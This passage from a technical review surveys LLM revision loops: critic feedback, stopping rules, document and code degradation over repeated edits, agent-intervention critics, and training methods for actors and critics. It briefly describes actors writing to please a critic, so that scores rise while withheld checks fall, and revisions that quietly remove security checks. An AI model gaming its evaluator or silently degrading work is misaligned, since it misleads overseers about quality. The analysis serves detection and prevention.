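| Analyser | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Reviewer | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Citation | 7.8 | 8.5 | 8.4 |

One round of revision raised every agent's score. The second lowered the scores of all but the extractor, which had started lowest and had the most mechanical job. The analyser and the reviewer ended slightly below where they had started. These differences are small, and the scores come from the same judge whose comments the agents were following.

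For a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, the researchers checked the system's output against limitations that authors and peer reviewers had identified in 2,700 papers, about 19 per paper. With three agents and no feedback, the system found 66.5% of these limitations. After feedback it found 53.8%, or two to three fewer per paper. A single prompt with no agents found 62.0%.

Meanwhile, the share of the system's own points that matched a real limitation rose from 36.6% to 44.8%. Al Azher and colleagues suggest that the feedback led the model to polish the points it already had instead of looking for others. Someone who read only the final list would find the points more accurate and could easily miss that the list had become less complete.

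### Damage that builds up over many edits

Repeated editing can also damage a document without a critic. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents, such as accounts, recipes and music notation, from 52 fields. They measured damage by asking for pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model might split an account ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger will match the original. A program compares the two versions using rules suited to the field. In a recipe, it counts a changed quantity of butter as damage, but not a reordered list of ingredients.

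The table shows the average similarity to the original document, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short trial can be a poor predictor of performance over a long one. In a longer test, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 after 100 edits and was still declining.

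Most of the damage came from a few bad edits, although the averages make it look gradual. Pairs of edits that lowered the score by 10 points or more accounted for at least 80% of the total loss. By the twentieth edit, the scores of 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents and 55% of GPT-5.4's had dropped that much at least once. The weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for a reader to notice.

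Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Giving models tools for editing files and running code didn't help, at least with the simple agent program that Laban and colleagues used. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

These edits were large reorganisations, and the models usually had to write out the whole document again. A round that changes a few sentences should do less damage, as when GPT-5.5 revised the research abstracts ten times and made few changes after the second round. Newer models will probably do better too. The tested version of GPT-4o, which was 16 months older than GPT-5.4, ended at only 14.7.

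Code that still works can lose other qualities, such as security. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten short programs in which tools and experts had found no security flaws. GPT-4o revised each one ten times under each of four kinds of instruction. The programs averaged 2.1 flaws after the first round, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Critical flaws rose by 37.6% over five rounds.

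| Instruction | Flaws found over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Add features | 158 |
| Make it faster | 124 |
| Make it better | 67 |
| Make it more secure | 38 |

In one case, the model was asked to speed up a function that managed memory. In the first round it removed a check that kept the program within its allotted memory, and by the seventh it had written its own memory system with several serious flaws. Some of the overall increase in flaws came from added features, which give a program more places for flaws, rather than from damage to existing code. But even when asked to improve security, the model introduced new flaws, often by using home-made or outdated cryptography.

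Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar test on 24 programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences had more flaws than at the start. For three other models, the researchers counted only high-risk flaws, which increased in 10.5% of sequences for GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Because this count is narrower, the figures can't show whether these models are safer than GPT-4o. A separate model reviewing the code also found more reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, in 42 to 53% of those sequences.

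One precaution is to run a security scanner after every round and reject any revision with new flaws. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 Nano, and by the scanner's count no sequence got worse. But the reviewing model found that hidden security problems increased in 20.8% of sequences (about 20 of 96), compared with 12.5% (about 12) without the scanner. That difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that scanning makes code less secure. It does show that code can become less secure without the scanner detecting it. In one sequence, a request to simplify the code led the model to delete a function that checked user input. The scanner missed this because it looks for known dangerous patterns, and the deletion didn't create one.

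### Signs to watch for

The builder can detect most of these problems by running withheld tests on every draft, not just the last. The critic's score isn't enough, because the critic is often part of the cause. For a report, the builder could check each draft against a list of facts that the report must contain, or have a person read a sample of drafts.

Here is an invented record of a loop that revises a research report. The builder has withheld 20 checks and listed 12 important findings from the first draft.

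| Draft | Critic's score | Withheld checks passed | Checks newly failed | Findings still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 11 | n/a | 12 |
| Round 1 | 7.0 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Round 2 | 8.0 | 16 | 1 | 12 |
| Round 3 | 9.0 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| Round 4 | 9.5 | 15 | 3 | 8 |

The critic's score rises in every round, but the outside measure is flat from round 2. That gap is the usual sign of an overrated revision or of an actor writing for its critic. To find out which, the builder can have the same model score the latest draft in a new call, without the loop's history. If the new score is much lower, the history is probably inflating the critic's score. If it is just as high, the model may overrate this kind of writing, and a different judge or an outside fact would be a more useful check.

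In round 3 the number of checks passed stays at 16 because the actor satisfied two more checks but broke two that had passed before, so the builder should compare results check by check. A check that passed in the last draft but fails in this one points to a specific edit, which makes the problem easier to find.

The last column shows shrinking coverage. By round 4 the report has lost a third of its important findings, although the critic gives it the highest score so far. A critic that sees only the latest draft can't detect what earlier rounds removed. The simplest safeguard is to list what each round deleted and look for lost facts, sources, tests, input checks and error handling. Growth is also worth checking, because in the study by Shukla and colleagues, a 10% increase in a program's complexity went with about 14% more security flaws.

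Small changes in any of these numbers may be noise. If a model does the grading, the builder can have it grade the same draft several times to see how much the score varies. A drop from 16 checks to 15 means little if repeated grading moves the total by one or two. A sudden large drop in a single document is worth investigating even if the average across documents has barely moved, since a few bad edits caused most of the damage that Laban and colleagues measured.

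## Deciding whether to revise, when to stop and which draft to keep

A loop can avoid much of this damage if its program correctly decides whether a draft needs revision, when to stop, and which version to return. The simplest loops instead revise every draft a fixed number of times and return the last one.

### Whether the draft needs revision

An actor told to revise usually changes something, even if the draft was fine. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a planner that guides an agent learning to play Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The actor writes three candidate plans of three steps each. The critic comments on the plans, ranks them, and sets a yes-or-no flag for whether the top plan needs changes. If the flag is "no", the program uses the top plan unchanged. If it is "yes",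 another model call, the refiner, reads all the plans and comments and writes the final plan.

When the researchers removed the flag, the refiner ran every time and changed plans that the critic had praised. For example, the critic found every step feasible in a top-ranked plan to place a table, collect stone and make a stone pickaxe. The refiner replaced it with the second-ranked plan: collect stone, place a furnace and make the pickaxe. The critic had already rejected that plan because making a pickaxe requires a table.

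The agent scored 17.6% across the game's 22 tasks with the flag and 16.7% without it. Its reward was 11.1 with the flag and 10.6 without. Both differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so the examples are better evidence of needless revision than the scores are. Revision itself was useful, since the score fell to 15.3% when there was no refiner and the critic wrote the final plan.

The refiner's published prompt already includes an instruction to keep the top plan if no change is needed. That apparently wasn't enough, so it is safer for the program to skip the refiner call when the critic's flag is "no". But the flag can also be wrong. In another example, the critic set it to "no" even though it had noted that two of the top plan's three steps weren't yet possible.

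A critic's verdict is also easier to use if the builder knows how often revision repairs and breaks drafts. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, apply the convergence formula to a single draft. Another round helps only if the chance $b$ that the draft is right is below a break-even point, which is the level where accuracy settles:

$$b < \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}$$

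The researchers estimate $b$ by having the critic check the draft eight times and applying Bayes' rule to the number of approvals.

They tested this on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, as both actor and critic. In an ordinary loop, revision repaired 42% of wrong answers and broke 2% of right ones, so the break-even point was about 95%. In a stress test, they gave the actor a corrupted copy of the problem when it revised, for example changing "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes". Revision then broke 79% of right answers, and the break-even point fell to 29%. The table applies Bayes' rule to the error rates they measured.

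| Approvals out of 8 | Chance the draft is right, ordinary loop | Chance the draft is right, stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23%: revise | 27%: revise |
| 5 | 66%: revise | 75%: keep |
| 6 | 92%: revise | 96%: keep |
| 7 | 99%: keep | 99%: keep |

A draft that passes six of eight checks is worth revising in one loop but not in the other, so no single confidence threshold suits every loop. The calculation assumes that errors in the checks are independent. A model that misreads a problem once may well misread it in all eight checks, in which case six approvals are weaker evidence than the table indicates.

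### Interrupting an agent during a task

The same trade-off applies to a critic that steps in while an agent is working. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Given a step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the first as riskier about 94% of the time. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of 15 actions.

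The table shows the percentage of tasks that three agents completed in HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (general assistant tasks) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The figures with the critic are for the best of four versions of the intervention, so they make it look more effective than it typically was.

| Agent | HotPotQA, alone | With critic | GAIA, alone | With critic | ALFWorld, alone | With critic |
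|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 18.9 | 14.5 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 16.6 |

The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. To explain this, let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, $r$ the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it ruins. Then

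$$\text{change in success rate} = pr - (1-p)d$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the intervention rescued about 12% of Qwen's failures and ruined about 56% of its successes, so it would help only if Qwen failed more than 82% of the time. Qwen failed about 89% of the time, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. The pilot's best gain was 4.7 points, and the full test's was 2.8. Such a pilot is cheap, but it gives only a rough value for $d$ when so few tasks succeed.

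A better critic wouldn't have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that success rates on HotPotQA would rise by just 4.0 to 7.7 points if the program undid actions only in runs that were going to fail. With no successes to ruin, the gain is $pr$, the failure rate times the share of failures rescued, so Qwen's 7.7 points mean the intervention rescued only about 18% of its failures. Undoing an action signals that something is wrong but doesn't show the agent what to do instead.

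Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would add 6.7 to 11.0 points, according to the paper's table (the text gives 11 to 17). A real judge would choose less well, but this approach can't disrupt a run that is going well.

On HotPotQA, all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when an agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it to start an unnecessary search. Letting the critic choose when to step in made little difference. Qwen completed 51% of the tasks when the critic chose, 49% when the program stepped in equally often but at random times, and 53% when there were no interventions before the sixth step. Without any intervention, Qwen completed 57%. More detailed warnings raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

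Both interventions were very simple, and an intervention that supplies a missing fact might rescue more runs. The formula also gives every failure the same weight, but a builder may reasonably accept some ruined runs to have a check before an agent deletes data or sends a payment.

### When to end the loop

When a draft can be tested automatically, the most valuable stopping rule is to stop revising it once it passes. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) studied this with very small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) on the 164 Python problems of HumanEval. One model wrote a program, the computer ran it against the tests, and a second model revised it using the error report.

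In one set-up, the first drafts solved 69 problems. When the second model had to revise every program, including those that already passed, the three rounds changed the total by −6, −7 and −22. When the loop stopped as soon as a program passed, the total rose from 69 to 91, then 98, then 99. The first round shows how rounds that each do more harm than good can still add up to a gain of 30 problems.

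With stopping, the model repaired 22 of the 95 failing programs in the first round. Without stopping, the number of passing programs fell by 6. If the model also repaired 22 programs in that case, it must have broken 28 that had passed.

| First round | Right before | Repaired | Broken | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise every program | 69 | 22 | 28 | 63 |
| Revise only failing programs | 69 | 22 | 0 | 91 |

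So the model's repairs were equally good in both cases, and the stopping rule kept it from revising programs it could only break. After three rounds, the totals were 34 and 99. The other three set-ups showed the same pattern, except that the third round left the total unchanged for a model specialised in code. That model solved 132 problems at first, 136 after one round, and no more after that.

These counts come from single runs, which McAndrews found overstated the results by 5 to 7% compared with averages over five runs. The same tests stopped the loop and scored it, so the loop had the perfect stopping check described earlier. Loops used in practice with incomplete tests don't have that check.

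The type of error can help the builder decide how long to keep revising. On HumanEval, revision fixed 50 to 67% of the failures caused by an undefined name, which the error report identifies exactly. It fixed only 4 to 24% of the failures where the program ran but gave a wrong answer. After a few failed attempts to fix a wrong answer, it may be worth switching to a stronger model or starting again.

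### Weighing another round against its cost

Passing the tests isn't a natural end point for work that can always be a little better, such as code that needs to run faster. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out when to stop in such cases. They scored each program from 0 to 1 for speed and memory use, with 0 for any program that failed its tests, and kept the best version so far. If $x$ is the best score so far, $x'$ the best score after another round, $v$ the value in dollars of a perfect score and $c$ the cost of a round, the loop should stop when

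$$v \times E[x' - x] \le c$$

where $E$ means the average over possible outcomes.

The rule relies on diminishing returns, meaning that the higher the score, the less another round is expected to add. The researchers ran ten rounds on 50 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose steadily. Because the best score so far can never fall, a round that isn't worth its cost now won't be worth it later either. The rule therefore needs only one threshold, the same in every round, and revision stops when the best score reaches it.

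Suppose a round costs 1 cent, about what Haiku cost in this study, and a perfect score is worth $1. If the score is 0.8 and another round would add 0.02 on average, that round is worth 2 cents and the loop should continue. Once the score reaches 0.9 and another round would add only 0.005 on average, the round is worth half a cent and the loop should stop. If a perfect score were worth only 1 cent, no round would be worth more than it costs.

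Hammar and colleagues then tried the rule on 50 new tasks, using three models and four values for a perfect score. In all 12 combinations, the rule gave a higher average value, after costs, than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. It also beat an earlier adaptive rule. The best fixed number changed with the value of a perfect score, so a builder who uses the same number for every job will often choose the wrong one. The paper shows the margins only in a bar chart, so it is hard to say how much money the rule would save.

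The threshold rule can waste money on tasks the actor can't do. It calls for revising low-scoring drafts because on average they have the most room to improve, so the actor keeps revising a program stuck at 0 until it reaches the limit of ten rounds. Ending the loop after two or three rounds without progress would limit this waste. The rule also needs a score that the builder can trust. Tests and timings provide one, but a model's opinion of its own work often doesn't.

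### Stopping when the edits get small

Stopping when edits become small doesn't require scoring the drafts. Wu, Xu and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5 revise research abstracts, suggest stopping after two consecutive revisions barely change the text. This rule takes little compute and suits light editing, where the main risk is running unnecessary rounds. They didn't test it on code, long documents or agents.

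A rule that stops revision when the draft barely changes can stop too early, because small edits can have large effects. Changing `<` to `<=` can fix a program, and deleting "not" can reverse a finding. The rule would also have accepted the failing code that Qwen3 Coder Flash kept resubmitting in the study by Yen and colleagues.

An agent can also fail to stop revising. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote a set of instructions for an AI assistant. The length settled at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of the distinct words were new each time, even though nothing had shown the previous version to be faulty. A loop like this would run until it reached its limit on rounds.

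If a test still fails when the text stops changing, the program should try something else, such as a fresh start or a different model.

### Which version to return

A revision loop's last draft isn't always the one it should return. In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) treat when to stop and which version to return as separate decisions. They studied systems that repeatedly edit a lasting set of instructions for a model and accept an edit only if it raises accuracy on a fixed set of validation tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on a set of trivia questions, their method stopped at round 4 instead of round 40 and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.4% on new questions, compared with 82.0% for the full run, and the method used 91.6% fewer tokens.

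To decide when to stop, the method compares every proposed edit with the current version, task by task. It can't rely on the accepted version's score, which stays flat whether the rejected edits were nearly good enough or terrible. In a simple form of the calculation, the program starts a running product at 1 and multiplies it by 1.202 for each task that the edit breaks, by 1.002 for each task with the same result, and by 0.802 for each task that it fixes. The loop stops when the product reaches 20. The program also starts a new product each round, so that early successes don't hide a later stall. It returns the version from just before the round whose product has grown the most.

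With these settings, reaching 20 takes about 1,500 unchanged results. That is practical for instructions tested on hundreds of tasks, but a single report with 20 requirements needs a simpler rule.

The simplest rule is to keep the draft with the best score. This works well when the score comes from good tests, but a total can hide a regression. In the median example, the first draft and the revision that always averages two neighbouring elements each pass two of the three tests, but not the same two. A stricter rule accepts a revision only if it passes every check that the current version passes and at least one more. Under this rule, the program would reject that revision and give the actor the newly failed test as feedback.

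The stricter rule protects finished work, but unreliable checks can make it reject sound revisions. If each of 20 checks independently fails a sound draft 3% of the time, the rule will reject about 46% of sound revisions ($1 - 0.97^{20}$). The program should rerun a failed check before rejecting a draft. The rule can also block a large reorganisation that has to break something temporarily. In that case, it is better to apply the rule only after the actor has finished.

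### When the scorer is unreliable

Keeping the best-scoring draft can work very badly if the scores are a poor measure of quality. Wu, Shen and colleagues compared several rules over five rounds of revision. One was the Bayes rule described above, which stops when the draft is probably good enough. Another, called VRR-Guard, keeps the first draft unless a later one gets at least five more approvals than the first, out of a possible eight. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right.

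| Loop | No revision | Five rounds, last draft | Bayes rule | Five-approval margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary loop | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, stress test | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

The Llama critic could barely tell right answers from wrong ones: it approved 39% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones. The Bayes rule failed because the program couldn't learn the critic's error rates from its votes. Keeping the draft with the most approvals scored 45 points less than using the five-approval margin. The votes carried almost no information, so picking the highest total was close to picking at random, and nearly all the later drafts were wrong.

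The margin protected the Llama loop mainly by rejecting its revisions, and 79.3% is no better than returning the first draft. In the ordinary loop, where revision rarely made drafts worse, the same margin lowered the score by 6.5 points compared with accepting all five rounds. A margin is therefore useful protection when a builder doesn't know how good the critic is. If a test on drafts with known answers shows that the critic can't distinguish correct drafts from incorrect ones, switching the loop off makes more sense.

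Because the problems were corrupted, these collapses are much worse than most builders will see. But a working loop can produce a similar mismatch if, for instance, the program shortens the task description before passing it to the actor.

The highest of several scores is biased upward, so the program can score the two or three top-scoring drafts again, in new calls or with checks it hasn't used before, and choose by the second score.

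### How one product handles these decisions

OpenHands, a coding agent, uses an experimental critic to decide whether to revise and when to stop. When the agent finishes a task, the critic estimates the chance that the work is successful and the chance of specific problems, such as insufficient testing. By default, the program starts another round if the estimated chance of success is below 60% or if any one problem is more than 75% likely, and it stops after three rounds at most. Before each new round, it sends the agent the estimated chance of success and a list of the likely problems, and tells it to check each requirement. This feature is off unless users enable it.

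Waiting until the agent has finished avoids the early interruptions that caused most of the harm in the study by Vasudev and colleagues. The second condition is also sensible, because a good overall score can hide one serious fault. But 60% is only a starting point. If the estimates are accurate, the agent should leave a draft rated at 45% unchanged when the break-even point is 29%, as in the stress test, but revise a draft rated at 70% when the break-even point is 95%.

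The OpenHands guide to the feature doesn't describe a way to return to an earlier version if a round makes the code worse. A user can add one by saving the code in version control before each round and running the project's tests on every saved version.

### Choosing rules for a task

The right rules depend mostly on what the program can check.

| Decision | Tests | A rubric | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
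| Revise? | If a test fails | If the critic names a requirement that the draft fails and the passage at fault | Only if there is new information, such as a reader's comment or a source |
| Stop? | When all tests pass, or after two rounds without a newly passed test | When the draft meets every requirement, or another round isn't worth its cost | After one round |
| Return? | The version that passes the most tests without failing any that passed before, confirmed on withheld tests | The latest version that still meets every requirement met earlier, graded again in a new call | The original, unless a person or a separate judge clearly prefers the revision without knowing which is which |

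In the first two cases, three or four rounds is a reasonable default limit, since most of the gains in the coding studies came by then. A builder with a few dozen right and wrong drafts can measure how often revision fixes the wrong ones and breaks the right ones, and use those rates instead of the default. If a task has neither tests nor a rubric, writing down even five requirements before the first draft moves it into the middle column.

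## Training actors and critics to work together

Better prompts and stopping rules change how a loop uses its models but leave the models unchanged. A builder who can train models can also teach the actor to use criticism, or teach the critic to write criticism that helps. Some training methods improve revision while the loop is running. Others use criticism only during training, so that the model writes better first answers without a critic. Scores from the two kinds of method can look alike, so a builder comparing them needs to know whether the model had a critic during the test.

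### Why ordinary training can leave criticism unused

Developers usually train an existing model further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good examples. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common version called GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same task, then compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

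$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. In both methods, the model usually sees a task and writes one answer, so it gets no practice at revising a draft.

Rewarding a model's second attempt after feedback may not be enough to teach it to use the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the total score over both attempts would be just as valid an objective if the feedback were meaningless text. A model can therefore raise its score by getting better at the task while ignoring the feedback.

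Fine-tuning on good examples can make a model worse at using criticism. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for three simulated environments: an online shop (WebShop), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and Minecraft crafting (TextCraft). Without fine-tuning, the actor, Llama 3 8B, averaged 12.7 alone and 61.4 with the critic. After fine-tuning on expert runs, it averaged 51.7 alone but only 62.2 with the critic.

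A stronger actor has less room to improve, but that can't explain the whole difference. On ScienceWorld, the fine-tuned actor scored 55.9 with the critic, while the untrained actor scored 68.5 with the same critic.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) describes SCoRe, an early attempt to train revision directly. The model gets no outside feedback, only an instruction to look for errors in its first answer and try again. The more obvious method, fine-tuning the model to imitate examples of wrong answers followed by right ones, worked badly for two reasons. The mistakes in the examples were collected before training and differed from those the model made afterward. The model also tended to learn to make few or no real changes on its second attempt.

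SCoRe instead uses reinforcement learning on the model's own current attempts, in two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's. The penalty stops the model from earning the reward by improving its first answer and repeating it. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

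As an actor improves, it makes different errors, so a critic trained on its earlier ones may give advice that the actor no longer needs.

### Training the actor to follow a critic

Yang, Ye and colleagues call their method Critique-Guided Improvement, or CGI. At each step of a task, the actor proposes five actions. The critic judges whether each action is allowed, helps with the task and avoids wasted steps, then grades it and suggests a change. The actor reads the critiques and chooses its final action.

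The researchers train the critic first. GPT-4 is given an expert's solution and writes critiques of the actor's proposals, and the researchers keep only the critiques from runs that succeed. They then fine-tune a second copy of Llama 3 8B on these critiques to act as the critic, which is not given the expert's solution.

The actor then attempts the training tasks with this critic, and the researchers again keep only the successful runs. One part of the training maximises

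$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid h, c)\right]$$

where $h$ is the history of the task so far, $c$ is the set of critiques, $a'$ is the action the actor took after reading them, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the actor assigns to that action. The actor also trains on whole successful runs, expert runs and ordinary conversations. The researchers repeat the process three times, each time fine-tuning the original model on newly collected data.

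The table shows the scores for Llama 3 8B.

| Set-up | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained actor, no critic | 13.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| Untrained actor, trained critic | 56.8 | 68.5 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Actor repeatedly fine-tuned on successful runs, no critic | 78.2 | 41.4 | 55.0 | 58.2 |
| CGI actor, trained critic | 76.2 | 78.4 | 68.0 | 74.2 |

The researchers tested CGI with the critic present, so the result measures how well the actor and critic work together at run time. Most of the gain over the untrained model came from adding the critic, and training the actor added another 13 points.

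In a test after the first of the three repetitions, Yang and colleagues removed from the actor's training data the examples that paired critiques with actions. The actor's average score fell from 68.5 to 50.4, below the 61.4 that the untrained actor reached with the same critic. Training on successful runs alone had apparently made the actor less able to use the critic.

The ScienceWorld scores may be unreliable because, according to the paper, the training tasks for that environment came from its test set. Without ScienceWorld, CGI's lead over repeated fine-tuning shrinks from 16.0 points to 5.5. On WebShop, CGI scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned actor without a critic.

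### Using criticism to improve first answers

Sometimes the critic is available only during training, for example because it is a person or needs the answer key. Song and colleagues developed two methods for this case.

In the first, called self-distillation, the model answers a question, receives a critique and writes a second answer. Training then treats the second answer as if the model had written it in response to the original question alone. If $x_0$ is the question, $y_1$ the second answer and $R$ its score, the model's parameters move in the direction

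$$\left(R(y_1) - b\right)\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

where $b$ is the average score of the first answers. This choice of $b$ matters. Suppose one of four first answers is right, and feedback makes all four second answers right. If the program compared the second answers with one another, as GRPO normally does, they would all be average and the model would learn nothing. Compared with the first answers, each is 0.75 better.

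The second method, feedback modelling, combines ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts with training the model to predict the critique of its answer. The model therefore learns from a failed attempt what was wrong, as well as that it failed.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger Qwen model wrote the critiques. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were right, with no feedback during the test.

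| Task | Reinforcement learning, one attempt | Reinforcement learning, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

On most tasks, giving the model two attempts in training barely improved its first answers, but on Binary Matrix it improved them a great deal. The new methods helped much more on the puzzles than on mathematics. Song and colleagues suggest this is because the puzzle tests closely resembled the training problems, while the mathematics tests differed more.

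A model that has learned to predict critiques through feedback modelling can also critique and revise its own answers at run time. In tests of up to five rounds, this raised accuracy, mostly in the first few rounds.

#### Saving feedback for complete failures

*MulFeRL* uses feedback only when every answer in a group is wrong. Those answers all get the same score, so GRPO learns nothing from comparing them. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group of eight about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$).

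Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, use GPT-4o to summarise what went wrong across the eight answers and how to fix it, without giving the solution. The program puts this feedback at the start of the model's reasoning and has it write eight new answers. The old answers aren't in the prompt, so the model isn't continuing from a failed draft. What happens next depends on the new answers:

- If some are right, ordinary GRPO compares them.
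- If all are right, GRPO again has nothing to compare, so a separate objective makes the new answers more likely relative to the failed ones.
- If all are wrong, the model gets one more round of feedback. If that fails too, the program skips the problem.

The researchers trained two models on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested them, without external feedback, on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.3% with MulFeRL, compared with 39.6% with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4%, compared with 61.2%. The gains are in first answers, although the output format includes a slot for feedback, where the model may write its own.

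MulFeRL also did best on a set of theorem-based questions after feedback from GPT-4o, but it was already ahead before the feedback, so this is weaker evidence that it had become better at using criticism.

When the same study reran feedback modelling, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average compared with GRPO (39.1% against 39.6%) but raised Qwen3-4B's by 1.5 points. The large gains on puzzles may therefore not carry over to other models and tasks.

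Another method, *FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains both abilities at once. A rule-based checker explains what is wrong with each first answer, and the model revises it several times. One training update makes good answers and revisions more likely in response to the original task. A second compares revisions of the same draft, so that the model learns to use the feedback. On a travel-planning test with 1,000 tasks, 68.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's first answers met every requirement, compared with 65.2% when it was trained with GRPO using the same number of attempts. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 87.4% and 84.2%.

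#### Explaining a mistake instead of only correcting it

When an expert model reviews an agent's work, the simplest training example it can provide is the action the agent should have taken. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agent learns more from an explanation of its mistake.

Suppose a customer-service agent changes a flight before checking whether the airline's policy allows it. The training example keeps that action in the prompt and adds a message that the action was wrong. The agent then learns to write the expert's critique and then the right action. Here, the critique is that the agent should have checked the policy first. The agent also trains on its own correct actions, but each of these counts only a tenth as much.

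The expert was Gemma 4 31B, which could see the reference actions and grading criteria. The researchers trained four models from the Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 families, including Gemma 4 31B itself, on customer service and WebShop. This table averages results across the eight combinations of model and environment.

| What the agent learned to write for a wrong action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 42.8% |
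| The corrected action, with the mistake removed from the prompt | 51.2% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake in the prompt | 52.5% |
| The critique alone | 57.4% |
| The critique and the corrected action | 59.5% |

Agents that learned only to explain their mistakes did better than those that learned only the right actions. Adding critiques to the corrected actions helped in all eight cases, but the gain ranged from 1.4 to 27.3 points, and much of the average gain came from one model on WebShop.

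The agents received no criticism during the test, so the gains show that they improved at choosing actions on their own. The experiment doesn't show whether they also became better at responding to criticism.

The expert's access to information mattered more than how the researchers prompted it. When the expert didn't have the reference actions and grading criteria, success on customer service fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller models. Yen and colleagues found something similar at run time, where a critic was more useful than a retry only if it had the rubric.

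Training models to copy the expert's own successful runs was sometimes much worse. On WebShop, the three smaller models completed only 15 to 19% of tasks after this training, down from 24 to 43% before it. They had learned to search like the expert but not when to stop, so they kept searching until they ran out of turns.

### Rewarding a critique for the revision it produces

A critic can learn to sound convincing or to spot errors without learning to give useful advice. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages. In one example, the critic correctly rejects a wrong answer after the first stage, but its suggestion is poor and the actor's revision is also wrong. After the second stage, the critic finds the error and gives advice that leads to the right answer.

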